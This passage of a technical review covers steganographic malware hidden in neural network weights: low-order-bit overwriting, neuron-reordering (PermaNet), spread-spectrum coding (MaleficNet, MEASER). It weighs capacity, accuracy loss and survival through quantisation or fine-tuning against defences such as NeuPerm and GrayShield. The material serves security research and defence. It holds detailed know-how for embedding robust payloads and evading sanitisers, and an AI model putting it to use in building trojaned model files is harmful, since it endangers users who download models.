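A rough formula ties these results together. Suppose an attacker writes a payload of P bits into a model with N weights, using k bits of each weight that carries any. The payload then occupies a share s = P/(kN) of the weights. If it looks random, fits within the f fraction bits and is no more concentrated in the important weights than elsewhere, the typical error across the whole model, relative to the size of the weights, is about

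ε ≈ 0.3 × 2ᵏ⁻ᶠ × √s

Model size affects the error through s. Putting the same payload into a model four times as large, with the same number of bits per weight, halves the error. The number of bits per weight matters much more, because each extra bit roughly doubles the error in the weights that carry it. The number format determines f, which is 23 for a 32-bit float and 7 for bfloat16.

When a 2.3 MB program nearly fills the last two bytes of each SqueezeNet weight, ε is about 0.2%, and the accuracy did not change. The formula no longer applies once the payload reaches the exponent, where changes can double or halve a single weight. Storing the same program in three bytes per weight reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy to close to zero.

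Accuracy barely changes until the errors reach some threshold and then drops steeply, rather than falling in proportion to ε, so no comparable formula predicts the loss. The threshold varies between networks and, as in AlexNet, between neighbouring layers of one network. The ratio of payload to file size is therefore a poor guide by itself to the loss of accuracy. With a payload of 40% of its size, GoogLeNet lost only a little accuracy under one three-byte method and failed completely under the other.

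### What carries over to current language models

Errors cancel out in a language model's sums much as they do in an image classifier's. The eight-bit copy of TinyLlama nearly always agreed with the original, even though most of its weights had small errors. The capacity figures from the old experiments, such as a fifth or a half of the file, do not carry over because they depend on 32-bit weights.

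Current models make up for this by having so many weights. A bfloat16 model with eight billion weights has 1 GB of last bits. The WannaCry ransomware sample in the EvilModel experiments was about 3.4 MB, so it would need the last bits of about 27 million weights, or 0.3% of the total. By the formula above, ε would be about 0.03%, compared with a typical error of about 0.17% from rounding the weights to bfloat16. The effect on benchmark scores should therefore be far too small to detect, although this is only an estimate.

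Few studies have directly measured how hiding data in the weights affects a language model's answers. Wood and Stringer wrote payloads into the low-order bytes of TinyLlama's weights, but they first loaded the model in 32-bit precision and used one matrix at a time. They were testing whether reordering the weights would destroy the payload, and they did not report how the low-order payloads affected the model's answers. Tan and colleagues tested their MEASER method on four language models. They ranked the weights by importance, then embedded the payload where it would harm performance least, a step that is useful only if some weights matter more than others.

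The surplus that compression research finds in bfloat16 weights is in the exponent, so it doesn't necessarily mean there is more room than this to hide data. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), Tan, Chen and colleagues studied models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights and found that a 16-bit weight holds only about 11 or 12 bits of information. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), the eight exponent bits hold about 2.6 bits of information, while the sign and fraction bits are almost full. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that seven exponent values cover more than 95% of the weights in models such as Llama 3. *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponent values cover at least 99% of the weights in Nemotron-H-8B, another language model.

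A compression program can shrink a model's weights because their exponents are predictable, but an attacker cannot simply overwrite the exponents, because they set the magnitude of each weight. The last fraction bits are close to random, so they hardly compress, yet the model may work just as well without them. How well a model compresses is therefore a poor guide to how much malware it can hold.

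A language model's output is also more sensitive to small errors than a classifier's. A classifier gives one answer per picture, so an error that doesn't change that answer has no visible effect. A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the reply. The infected model's wording may therefore differ from the clean model's even if its benchmark score is the same.

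A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so even the smallest change moves it by a whole level. StegoNet's results with compressed classifiers suggest that a payload spread over most of a model's four-bit weights would ruin the model. But a payload of a few megabytes would change only a small share of the weights in a model with billions of them. StegoNet doesn't show whether such a model would still work, because its largest compressed network had only about 11 million weights.

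## Hiding data by reordering neurons

Wood and Stringer's method, PermaNet, stores the payload in the order of the neurons without changing any weight's value, whereas overwriting low-order bits changes the weights slightly. This is possible because a network's answers do not depend on the order in which the file lists the neurons of a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) traces this property to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen.

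### Why the order makes no difference

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons and one output. For some input, the neurons produce 2, 5 and 0, and the output layer multiplies these by weights of 3, 1 and 4. The output is 2×3 + 5×1 + 0×4 = 11. Putting the neurons in the order second, third, first and moving the output weights to match changes the sum to 5×1 + 0×4 + 2×3, which is still 11. If the neurons move but the output weights stay where they were, the sum is 5×3 + 0×1 + 2×4 = 23, and the network gives the wrong answer.

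In general, a two-layer network computes

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

where x is the input, W₁ has one row of weights for each hidden neuron, W₂ has one column for each, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts a list of numbers into a new order. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP changes nothing. Reordering the neurons turns W₁ into PW₁, and reordering the next layer to match turns W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

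W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The first step works because ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it. A layer with *m* neurons can therefore appear in *m*! orders (*m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1), all of which give the same function.

### The same symmetry in a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mistral 7B). An embedding table supplies the starting list, and each layer calculates a new list from the current one and adds the two together. The addition works only if both lists are in the same order, so anyone who reorders the entries has to reorder them the same way throughout the model.

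Wood and Stringer prove that this can be done. They apply P to the columns of the embedding table, multiply every matrix that reads the list by Pᵀ, and multiply every matrix that writes to it by P. In an attention layer, which lets tokens draw on earlier ones, the reordered list XP is multiplied by the reordered matrix PᵀW. Since XPPᵀW = XW, the layer's internal calculation is unchanged. Its result then comes out in the new order for the next layer. The normalisation steps between layers divide the list by its root mean square, which is the same in any order. At the end, the Pᵀ in the matrix that converts the list into a score for each possible token cancels the last P.

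This reordering moves weights in every matrix of a standard transformer, but the whole model must share a single order. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, a more elaborate version of the two-layer network above. The hidden neurons in each block can be put in any order, independently of the other layers. These blocks provide most of PermaNet's capacity.

Both reorderings were already known. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) had used them to mark copies of a model so that its owner could trace a leak. *TokenMark* (2024) had stated a similar theorem for the layers between the embedding table and the output. Wood and Stringer added a proof for the whole model and a way to store arbitrary data in the order.

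### How an order stores data

Three neurons, A, B and C, have six possible orders. Sender and recipient can number them alphabetically and let the first four stand for two bits:

| Order | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | unused | unused |

To send the bits 10, the sender puts B first, then A, then C. The six possible orders can hold log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, but only whole bits are usable here, so two orders are unused. With *n* distinct neurons, the capacity is log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down.

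The recipient has to know which neuron is A. Keeping a copy of the original model would solve this, but PermaNet doesn't need one. Both sides agree on a rule that sorts the neurons by the values of their weights, and the sorted order serves as the alphabet. The rule fails if two neurons are identical, though Wood and Stringer consider the chance of this negligible in practice.

Capacity grows faster than the number of neurons, because each added neuron has more possible positions than the last. Three neurons can store less than one bit each, while the 14,336 neurons in one of Mistral 7B's feed-forward blocks can store more than 12 bits each, or about 22 KB in total. Mistral 7B has 32 such blocks. Mixture-of-experts models can hold far more, because each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the neurons in each can be reordered separately, even though the model uses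 only a few experts per layer for any one token.

| Model | Feed-forward blocks | Neurons in each | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 22 | 5,632 | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 14,336 | 714 KB |
| Codestral 22B | 56 | 16,384 | 1.4 MB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 768 | 2,880 | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 3.8 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4,608 | 2,880 | 16.7 MB |

The figures for the 70B and 120B models are calculations, since both models were too large for Wood and Stringer's experiments.

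These amounts are small compared with what the spare precision of the weights can hold. Reordering neurons can hide 714 KB in Llama 3 8B, the same as in Mistral 7B, whereas the last bits of Llama 3 8B's weights could hold about 1 GB. The 3.4 MB WannaCry sample from the EvilModel experiments would not fit in the order of Mistral 7B's neurons but would fit in that of Llama 3.3 70B. But MaleficNet hid malware samples as small as a few kilobytes in neural networks.

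Fernandez and colleagues' watermark stores far less, only 64 bytes in a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model. For each byte, they prepare 256 reorderings of one part of the model and apply one of them. To read the byte, the owner applies all 256 to the original weights and picks the one that best matches the marked copy. The reorderings differ enough that the owner can still tell them apart after someone fine-tunes or coarsely quantises the copy. PermaNet uses nearly all the available orders, so it lacks this margin for error. Wood and Stringer say that quantisation or pruning would destroy a PermaNet payload, and they assume the victim runs the model exactly as downloaded.

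### An image hidden in Mistral 7B

Wood and Stringer tested the method by filling Mistral 7B's capacity for hidden data with a harmless animated GIF from Wikimedia Commons. The image took up 703,718 bytes, and a comment of 10,752 bytes padded it to the limit of 714,470. They saved the reordered model as a safetensors file and recovered the image from it perfectly.

They also ran the 500-sentence comparison used for TinyLlama on the reordered model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's at 98.7% of positions, and its ten most likely tokens were the same set as the original's at 88.2%.

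The differences come from rounding. A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers. If a processor rounded every partial sum to bfloat16, 256 + 1 would round back to 256, and so would adding a second 1. Adding the two 1s first would give 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Real processors often keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the errors but does not remove them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that these small errors usually don't change the top token, but they can swap two tokens with almost equal scores.

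If rounding causes the differences, they should shrink as precision rises, and with TinyLlama they did. Wood and Stringer measured the gap between the two models' predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence fell from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit. A mistake in the theorem, or in the code that applied it, would have left a gap even at high precision.

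Higher precision also makes an unmodified model's output more consistent when the hardware changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together) and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation in the top token's probability.

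### Is it lossless?

Wood and Stringer call PermaNet "theoretically lossless", and in exact arithmetic it is. They also describe the practical loss as smaller than that of quantisation levels that people consider nearly lossless. That is true of TinyLlama on all their measures, but the results for Mistral 7B are mixed:

| Mistral 7B compared with the original | Reordered (worst of five trials) | 8-bit GGUF (Q8_0) | 6-bit GGUF (Q6_K) |
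|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token | 98.6% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Same ten top tokens | 88.1% | 84.2% | 67.1% |
| KL divergence | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.103 |
| Largest change in a token's raw score | 5.8 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Reordering preserved the top tokens slightly better than mild eight-bit quantisation did, but it changed the probabilities nearly twice as much, as measured by KL divergence. Six-bit quantisation did worse than both on every measure. So for Mistral, reordering could fairly be described as about as harmless as eight-bit quantisation.

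GPT-OSS 20B drifted further, agreeing with the original on the top token 97.1% of the time when every part of the model was reordered. Wood and Stringer give no quantised version for comparison. Perhaps the mixture of experts amplifies small errors, since a rounding difference could send a token to a different expert when two experts are nearly tied. By contrast, Fernandez and colleagues found that reordering changed only 0.2% of the next tokens in a LLaMA model with 16-bit weights, so the size of the drift depends on the model and the set-up.

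These percentages describe single predictions on existing text, but in a generated reply one swap can change everything after it. If swaps happened independently at 1.3% of positions, about 73% of 100-token replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because a model's predictions tend to be more confident on text it generated than on other text. Different wording also doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Gilkarov and Dubin reordered the neurons in four image classifiers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed the same in three and fell by 0.002 percentage points in the fourth, VGG11, which is one picture in 50,000. On SQuAD, a reading test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 18.09 before reordering and an average of 18.01 afterwards, a difference well within the variation between runs.

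The GIF experiment tested only storage and recovery. Wood and Stringer ran the extractor themselves, and the payload was an image, which does nothing when recovered. For a real attack they assume, as earlier researchers did, that a small extractor runs when the victim loads the model. With a safetensors file, something other than the file would have to start the extractor. They acknowledge that the extraction process is "rather involved", although the code needs no information about the particular payload.

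Antivirus software could also catch malware hidden with PermaNet once the extractor has reassembled it. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik made this point about an earlier method in Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI's Neurons and It Worked Scarily Well*.

### Reordering as a defence

Other hiding methods depend on position. For example, an extractor that reads low-order bits needs each piece of the payload to be where the attacker left it. A defender can scramble such a payload by reordering the neurons at random, and the model will still work. The defender doesn't need to know whether the file contains a payload.

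Two groups proposed this defence in the autumn of 2025. In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) shuffled each layer of five ResNet image classifiers and added a step after each layer to restore the order of its outputs. This destroyed MaleficNet payloads of 100 to 10,240 bytes in all five networks without reducing accuracy, but the extra steps made the networks 26% to 48% slower to run.

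Gilkarov and Dubin's method, NeuPerm, avoids that drawback by adjusting the next layer's weights, as in the derivation above. They also tested it on MaleficNet, using nine malware samples hidden in Llama-3.2-1B. MaleficNet's extractor works only if the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 1. The ratio was between 6.9 and 7.8 before the reordering and negative for every sample afterwards.

But NeuPerm moves only about 60% of that model's weights. It reorders feed-forward neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), but not the embedding table. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge in their security analysis that an attacker can evade the method by putting the whole payload in weights that it doesn't move. Llama-3.2-1B has hundreds of millions of these weights, enough to hold tens of megabytes even at one bit per weight.

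Wood and Stringer tested this weakness on TinyLlama. They hid payloads in one matrix at a time and counted how often each defence made them unrecoverable:

| Location of the payload | NeuPerm, MaleficNet payload | NeuPerm, short payload in low-order bits | NeuPerm, low-order bits of the whole matrix | Wood and Stringer's method, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
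| Feed-forward block | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention | 77% | 77% | 98% | 100% |

NeuPerm's failures on attention weights depend on chance. It moves these weights in large groups, and a TinyLlama layer has only four. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and in seven of these at least two groups stay in place, which leaves enough of the MaleficNet payload for its error correction to recover the rest. NeuPerm should therefore succeed 71% of the time, reasonably close to the 77% that Wood and Stringer observed over 100 trials. A short payload in the low-order bits fits inside the first group and survives whenever that group stays in place, which happens in six of the 24 orders. More groups would help, but even Llama 3.3 70B has only eight in each layer, so a short payload would still survive one time in eight.

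Wood and Stringer's defence does not rely on chance because it uses only derangements, which are reorderings that leave nothing in its original place. It also reorders the token lists throughout the model, so it covers the embedding table.

To remove a PermaNet payload, the defender also has to reorder the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The rule that identifies each neuron ignores the order of the weights within it, so reordering only the token lists would leave the data in those blocks readable. When Wood and Stringer reordered both in the Mistral model that contained the GIF, the image was no longer recoverable. The cleaned model's top token matched the original's 98.75% of the time, about the same as before the cleaning. A defender who wants a closer match can run the model at higher precision, but an attacker cannot choose the precision that a victim uses.

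### Limits of the defence

Reordering changes only the weights, so it doesn't remove malicious code elsewhere in the download. The defender must first open the file without running any such code, for instance in an isolated environment. The tool must also account for the model's architecture. GPT-OSS, for example, has extra constants in its attention layers and in the part that chooses experts, so Wood and Stringer also had to reorder the experts and attention heads to move all of these constants. NeuPerm's licence allows only non-commercial use, and a patent is pending, according to danigil's *NeuPerm* repository on GitHub.

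Wood and Stringer conclude that their reordering defeats every published method of hiding malware in the weights. They tested three of these methods and infer that the others would fail because they also need the hidden data to stay in place, but a new method might not have that weakness. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that an attacker could sort a layer's weights by value before hiding data in them. The extractor could then undo any shuffle by sorting the weights again, although it is unclear whether such a payload would survive retraining.

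Watermark researchers have already found ways to restore the original order of shuffled neurons. *Find the Lady* (2023) presents one such method. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, report a watermark that survives reordering in Llama, Phi and Gemma models. The model's owner compares the suspect model's embedding table with the original, matches the most similar parts to restore the order, and then reads the mark. The owner already has the original weights, but malware using the same approach would need access to them on the victim's computer, which would make its extractor harder to pass off as a few harmless lines of code.

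## Payloads that survive fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation

Many users fine-tune, prune or quantise a downloaded model before they run it. These steps change enough bits to destroy most simple payloads, because a program needs practically every bit to be right.

A 0.02 MB sample of the Stuxnet worm, the smallest payload in several of these experiments, has about 160,000 bits. If an alteration flips each bit with probability *p*, the payload survives intact with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. This probability is about 20% when *p* is 1 in 100,000, and about one in nine million when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Fine-tuning flips a far larger share of the bits. For example, changing a 32-bit weight of 0.015 by 0.000001 scrambles roughly its last ten bits.

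Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, argue that one flipped bit is enough to corrupt malware hidden with EvilModel's methods or most of StegoNet's. In practice, some flips would be harmless, such as those in a program's padding, but a compressed or encrypted payload has few bits that can change safely. Other kinds of data tolerate errors better. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes a way to hide medical scans in a network's weights, and after four-bit quantisation the recovered scans lose quality gradually. For a program to survive the same quantisation, an attacker has to store it with enough redundancy to repair every error.

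### Spreading each bit over many weights

Hitaj and colleagues' own method, MaleficNet, gets this redundancy from spread-spectrum coding, which treats the weights as a noisy channel and the payload as a weak signal sent through it. Suppose a payload bit *b* is either +1 or −1. A secret seed generates a list of random signs *c*₁, …, *c*ₛ, one for each of *s* weights, and the attacker adds a small amount γ to each weight or subtracts it:

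wᵢ′ = wᵢ + γcᵢb

The extractor regenerates the signs from the seed, multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results. Since cᵢ² is always 1, the total is

Σ cᵢwᵢ′ = sγb + Σ cᵢwᵢ

The payload's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to *s*. The original weights are unrelated to the random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows only with √*s*. With 10,000 weights of typical size 0.02 and a γ of 0.001, the signal is 10 and the noise about 2, so the sign of the total almost certainly gives the right bit. With only 100 weights, the signal is 0.1 and the noise about 0.2, so the reading is unreliable.

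Using 10,000 separate weights for every bit would be extravagant, so MaleficNet stores many bits in the same weights, each with its own list of signs. In one example from Hitaj and colleagues, 100 bits share 600 weights. For a whole block of bits the equation becomes

w′ = w + γCb

where each column of C holds the signs for one bit. The lists overlap slightly, so the bits also interfere with one another.

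The strength of the signal has a price, which a rough calculation from these equations makes visible. Let *r* be the number of weights per stored bit (six in the example), and *u* the typical change to a weight divided by the weight's typical size. The ratio of signal power to noise power is then about

SNR ≈ r × u² / (1 + u²)

Recovery requires a ratio above 1. With six weights per bit, *u* has to be at least 0.45, which means changing each weight that carries the payload by nearly half its typical size. With 100 weights per bit, a change of a tenth would be enough, but the payload would take up far more of the model. A stronger signal is easier to read but does more damage to the network. Hitaj and colleagues found no way to predict how much damage a given network would tolerate, and chose γ by trial, between 0.00001 and 0.009.

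An error-correcting code repairs the bits that still come out wrong. The simplest code stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority value. MaleficNet uses a more efficient kind, a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, which adds check bits that record whether small groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A wrong bit makes several checks fail, and the decoder searches for the most likely set of errors that would explain the failures. These check bits make up half of what MaleficNet stores. It also stores 200 known bits, from which the extractor estimates the noise, and a digital fingerprint of the malware to confirm that the recovered copy is exact.

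This encoding makes the payload bulky. Each byte becomes 16 stored bits, and each bit takes six weights, so one byte occupies 96 weights, whereas EvilModel could fit three bytes into a single weight.

### Does it leave accuracy alone?

Hitaj and colleagues embedded malware samples of up to 1.88 MB in five ImageNet classifiers. The last column below shows how many images per model a tester would need to detect the loss in accuracy, calculated with the earlier sample-size formula for separate samples.

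| Network | Weights | Payload | Clean accuracy | Infected accuracy | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 134 million | 0.02 MB | 73.37% | 73.34% | 34 million |
| VGG16 | 134 million | 1.88 MB | 73.37% | 71.72% | 11,500 |
| ResNet101 | 42.5 million | 0.59 MB | 76.96% | 74.51% | 4,800 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 0.10 MB | 75.69% | 74.59% | 24,200 |
| DenseNet | 7 million | 0.02 MB | 62.13% | 61.22% | 44,800 |
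| DenseNet | 7 million | 0.08 MB | 62.13% | 52.36% | 400 |

At 96 weights per byte, the 1.88 MB payload would need about 180 million weights, which is more than VGG16 has. The team therefore presumably used fewer weights per byte for the larger payloads than in their example.

According to the paper's abstract, the technique "does not degrade the performance of the model". SRI's *A new security threat to AI models*, a summary from the research institute where one of the team works, describes an infected model that performs its original task "perfectly". That is a fair description of VGG16 with Stuxnet, which lost 0.03 points, too little for any realistic test to detect. It is wrong for the larger payloads. DenseNet lost almost ten points with a payload of 0.08 MB. A tester with a clean model for comparison could detect every other loss in the table using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard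 test set.

The team's definition of failure also makes the method look better than it is. An embedding failed only if accuracy fell by more than ten points, so DenseNet's 9.77-point loss counts as a success. The next larger sample they tried on ResNet101, at 0.77 MB, failed. On an easier task, telling cats from dogs, ResNet101's accuracy fell from 98.15% to 93.45% with a 0.41 MB payload.

A small absolute difference can also be a large relative one. PassGPT, a model that guesses passwords, matched 1.25% of a test list when clean and 1.10% with a 0.59 MB payload. That drop of 0.15 percentage points is 12% of its successful guesses.

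The results for Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, look much better. Its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 15,908 questions, was 45.3% when clean and between 44.3% and 46.3% with different payloads. Some infected versions scored higher than the clean one, which suggests that most of the variation is noise. The comparison is less exact than it looks, because with the smallest payload the score fell slightly in all four subject groups but the average rose. That should not happen if both sets of scores come from the same evaluation and use the same weighting.

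The accuracy claim therefore holds for payloads that are small relative to the network. Language models are so large that most malware is small by comparison.

### Why later changes do little harm

The extractor treats the original weights as noise, and the signal is strong enough to be recovered despite them. Fine-tuning adds only a little more noise. If it changes each weight by a tenth of the typical weight, the noise power from the weights rises by only 1%, because the power of independent noise adds and 0.1² is 0.01.

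Hitaj and colleagues used their MaleficNet method to hide Stuxnet in a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then retrained the network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The signal-to-noise ratio dropped at first, then levelled off at about 7.5 decibels, or 5.6 to 1. They also retrained an infected ResNet101 on three tasks in a row, and the payload remained fully recoverable. In a comparison of methods, they fine-tuned infected ResNet50 networks for 10 to 200 passes through the training data. Even limited fine-tuning disrupted payloads hidden with StegoNet and EvilModel, while those hidden with MaleficNet stayed intact.

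These experiments used only the 0.02 MB sample. A megabyte-sized payload uses far more of the network, and the attacker may have to weaken the signal to preserve accuracy, which would make the payload easier to corrupt. The paper does not report whether such payloads survive retraining.

Pruning weakens the signal more directly. Zeroing a random share of the weights reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by the same share. Mei and Stamp removed a third of ResNet-50's weights without lowering its accuracy. Removing that share at random would cut a ratio of 5.6 to about 3.7, which still leaves the payload comfortably readable. Hitaj and colleagues pruned an infected ResNet-50 at several levels and describe the payload as highly resilient, whereas the older methods fail as soon as pruning zeroes a weight that holds part of the payload.

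Removing whole neurons, however, shifts the positions of the remaining weights, so the extractor reads the wrong ones. Hitaj and colleagues concede that this defeats both MaleficNet and the older methods. They add that removing neurons without ruining the model takes expertise and suitable data, and that an attacker could prune the network first, leaving little to remove.

In the half-precision experiment, Llama 2 was already in bfloat16 when the payloads were embedded. The result therefore shows that a 16-bit file can carry a MaleficNet payload, but not that a payload survives conversion from a more precise format. The paper states that quantising a model after embedding removes the payload, but reports no measurement.

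Tan and colleagues embedded MaleficNet payloads in four language models, quantised the models to eight and four bits, and recovered every bit of the payloads. This result is consistent with the formula. Rounding to four bits typically moves a weight by roughly a tenth of the size of a typical weight, so it should disturb a MaleficNet payload about as little as moderate fine-tuning does. Quantisation is therefore probably not a reliable way to remove spread-spectrum payloads.

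A different attack also suggests that spreading each bit over many weights works in language models. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious add-on for training software that hides the training settings, such as the learning rate, in the finished model's weights. It spreads each bit over 1,024 weights, which reduces the effect of later random changes by a factor of √1,024, or 32. The paper reports that the settings were recovered without error in 19 combinations of model and dataset, and that the hidden data survives fine-tuning, pruning and resetting of the low-order bits. But the settings take up only a few dozen bits, and at 1,024 weights per bit, even the small Stuxnet sample would need 164 million weights.

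### MEASER: a version for language models

Tan and colleagues' method, MEASER, also uses an LDPC code and stores each bit in six weights, but it writes the bit by rounding each weight to a multiple of some step. Even multiples stand for 0 and odd ones for 1. If the step is 0.01 and the weight is 0.373, storing a 1 changes the weight to 0.37 (37 steps), and storing a 0 changes it to 0.38 (38 steps). The extractor finds the nearest multiple, so it reads the bit correctly as long as later changes to the weight stay below half a step. Larger weights have larger steps, so they change more than small ones.

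MEASER looks for the layer where changes do the least harm, then embeds malware in that layer's largest weights. Tan and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights), ChatGLM3 (6 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They joined 12 malware samples, totalling 6.65 MB, into one sequence and embedded it repeatedly.

Harm here means the larger of two relative changes, one in the model's accuracy and one in how well it predicts text. It was between 0.1% and 0.3% before any further alteration, at most 0.7% after quantisation, and between 1.5% and 2.6% after light fine-tuning.

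The table gives the share of payload bits that the extractor recovered incorrectly. A share of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Method | 8-bit GGUF | 4-bit methods | LoRA | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 0.46–0.49 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 | 0 |
| FREEZER (simpler error correction) | 0.10–0.16 | 0.11–0.25 | 0.12–0.20 | 0 |
| MaleficNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEASER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

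LoRA and P-tuning fine-tune a language model with little compute. LoRA trains a small correction to the weights, and Tan and colleagues made sure it covered the weights holding the payload. P-tuning trains extra inputs and leaves the weights unchanged, so even the simplest payload survived it. The fine-tuning lasted three passes through the data and was much lighter than in MaleficNet's image experiments.

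MaleficNet matched MEASER's zero errors, but the models kept less than 0.3% of their performance by this measure. This seems to contradict the Llama 2 results from Hitaj and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the amount embedded. One copy of the 1.88 MB sample, at 96 weights per byte, would take up less than 3% of Llama 2's weights, whereas Tan and colleagues repeated the payload throughout the comparison models. A signal strong enough to read can ruin a model when it is spread across all the weights, even if it would be harmless in a few per cent of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how MaleficNet would perform with a single payload.

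MEASER reports zero errors with all three four-bit quantisation methods, which is hard to explain from the published description. Tan and colleagues credit the safety margin of half a step. With their setting and a 16-bit format that has ten fraction bits, half a step is at most 0.1% of the weight. Rounding to four bits can move a weight by about 6% of the largest weight in its group, far beyond the margin. The largest weights in each group may change less, because some quantisation methods set their scale by them, but it is not obvious that this explains the result for all three methods. Either the experiments used a larger step than the paper gives, or another part of the method protects the payload.

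The same setting casts doubt on the claim that randising low-order bits cannot remove a MEASER payload without making the model useless. Overwriting the last few bits of each weight should destroy a payload stored that close to the end, and by the paper's measurements the models tolerate changes to about ten of each weight's 16 bits. The claim could hold if the attacker uses higher bits.

Tan and colleagues also embedded payloads in models that were already quantised. Altering the last bit of each weight in one layer of a four-bit Llama 2 or ChatGLM3 reduced performance by little more than 1%. A large four-bit model can evidently carry some hidden data, which helps answer a question left open by StegoNet's small compressed networks. Tan and colleagues put the capacity at 25% of the model's size, but that would require using every layer, and in their own tests changing the last bit throughout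 the model did serious harm. One layer out of 32 could hold hidden data equal to less than 1% of the file's size, which is still about 25 MB in a seven-billion-weight model.

The threat model assumes that the attacker is the model's provider, who can change both the weights and the code that runs when the file opens, and who adds the payload just before sharing the model. Tan and colleagues consider this the only practical case, because an outsider would first have to find a security flaw in the hub or the loading software. MEASER's extractor, like the one for StegoNet's sign-mapping, has to include a list of the weights that hold the payload. With six weights per payload bit in a layer of 200 million weights, a plain list of their positions would be over 150 times the size of the payload, which would undo much of the concealment.

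Whether a payload survives quantisation matters less if its extractor is code that runs when the original file is loaded. Converting the model to GGUF requires opening the original, which may already start the extractor. The converted file has no place for such code, so something else would have to extract any hidden data that survived.

### Removing payloads on purpose

Ordinary alterations to a model destroy payloads by accident, but in *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to destroy them deliberately by overwriting the low-order bits of every weight in the main layers. They tested this on four 32-bit transformers, two that classify text and two that classify images, replacing the last 19 of the 23 fraction bits. The replacement values follow a Gray code, a sequence in which each number differs from the one before by a single bit.

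The experiments used two pieces of malware, a 134 KB script and a 9 MB program, hidden in five ways: unmodified, with the bits shuffled, with three copies of each bit, with five copies of each bit, and with a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. The table shows averages over the five methods.

| Treatment | Payload bits still correct | Accuracy lost (points) | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
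| GrayShield | 50.0% | −0.10 | 0.05 s |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.13 | 0.04 s |
| Rounding to eight bits and back | 50.2% | 0.17 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning on 256 examples | 54.5% | 0.45 | 13 s |
| Adding random noise | 61.8% | −0.04 | 0.6 s |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | 0.02 | 2.6 s |

Guessing would get half the bits right, but a program becomes useless before recovery falls that low. Even random flips, the weakest treatment in the table, would leave thousands of errors in a copy of the script stored without error correction. The differences between treatments matter when the attacker uses error correction. If errors are random, a recovery rate of 54.5% still preserves some information, so a code with roughly 170-fold redundancy could in principle preserve a payload through the fine-tuning, although no amount of redundancy would help at exactly 50%.

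For their method, GrayShield, Foundjem and colleagues prove that if the sanitiser replaces every bit the extractor reads, and chooses the new bits without reference to the payload, the extractor's input contains no information about the payload. The proof doesn't require the Gray code or a secret key, and it applies equally to the fixed pattern. GrayShield's practical advantages over that pattern are that its results vary less between models and it disturbs the overall distribution of the weights about 25 times less.

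The guarantee covers only the bits that the sanitiser overwrites, and a MaleficNet payload also changes higher bits. Replacing the last 19 fraction bits moves a weight by no more than about 6%. By the formula above, that would add less than half a per cent to the noise power, so a MaleficNet payload would probably survive. Foundjem and colleagues did not test this, and they list payloads in higher bits as outside the method's scope. They also did not test 16-bit models, in which a defender could overwrite far fewer bits without harming accuracy.

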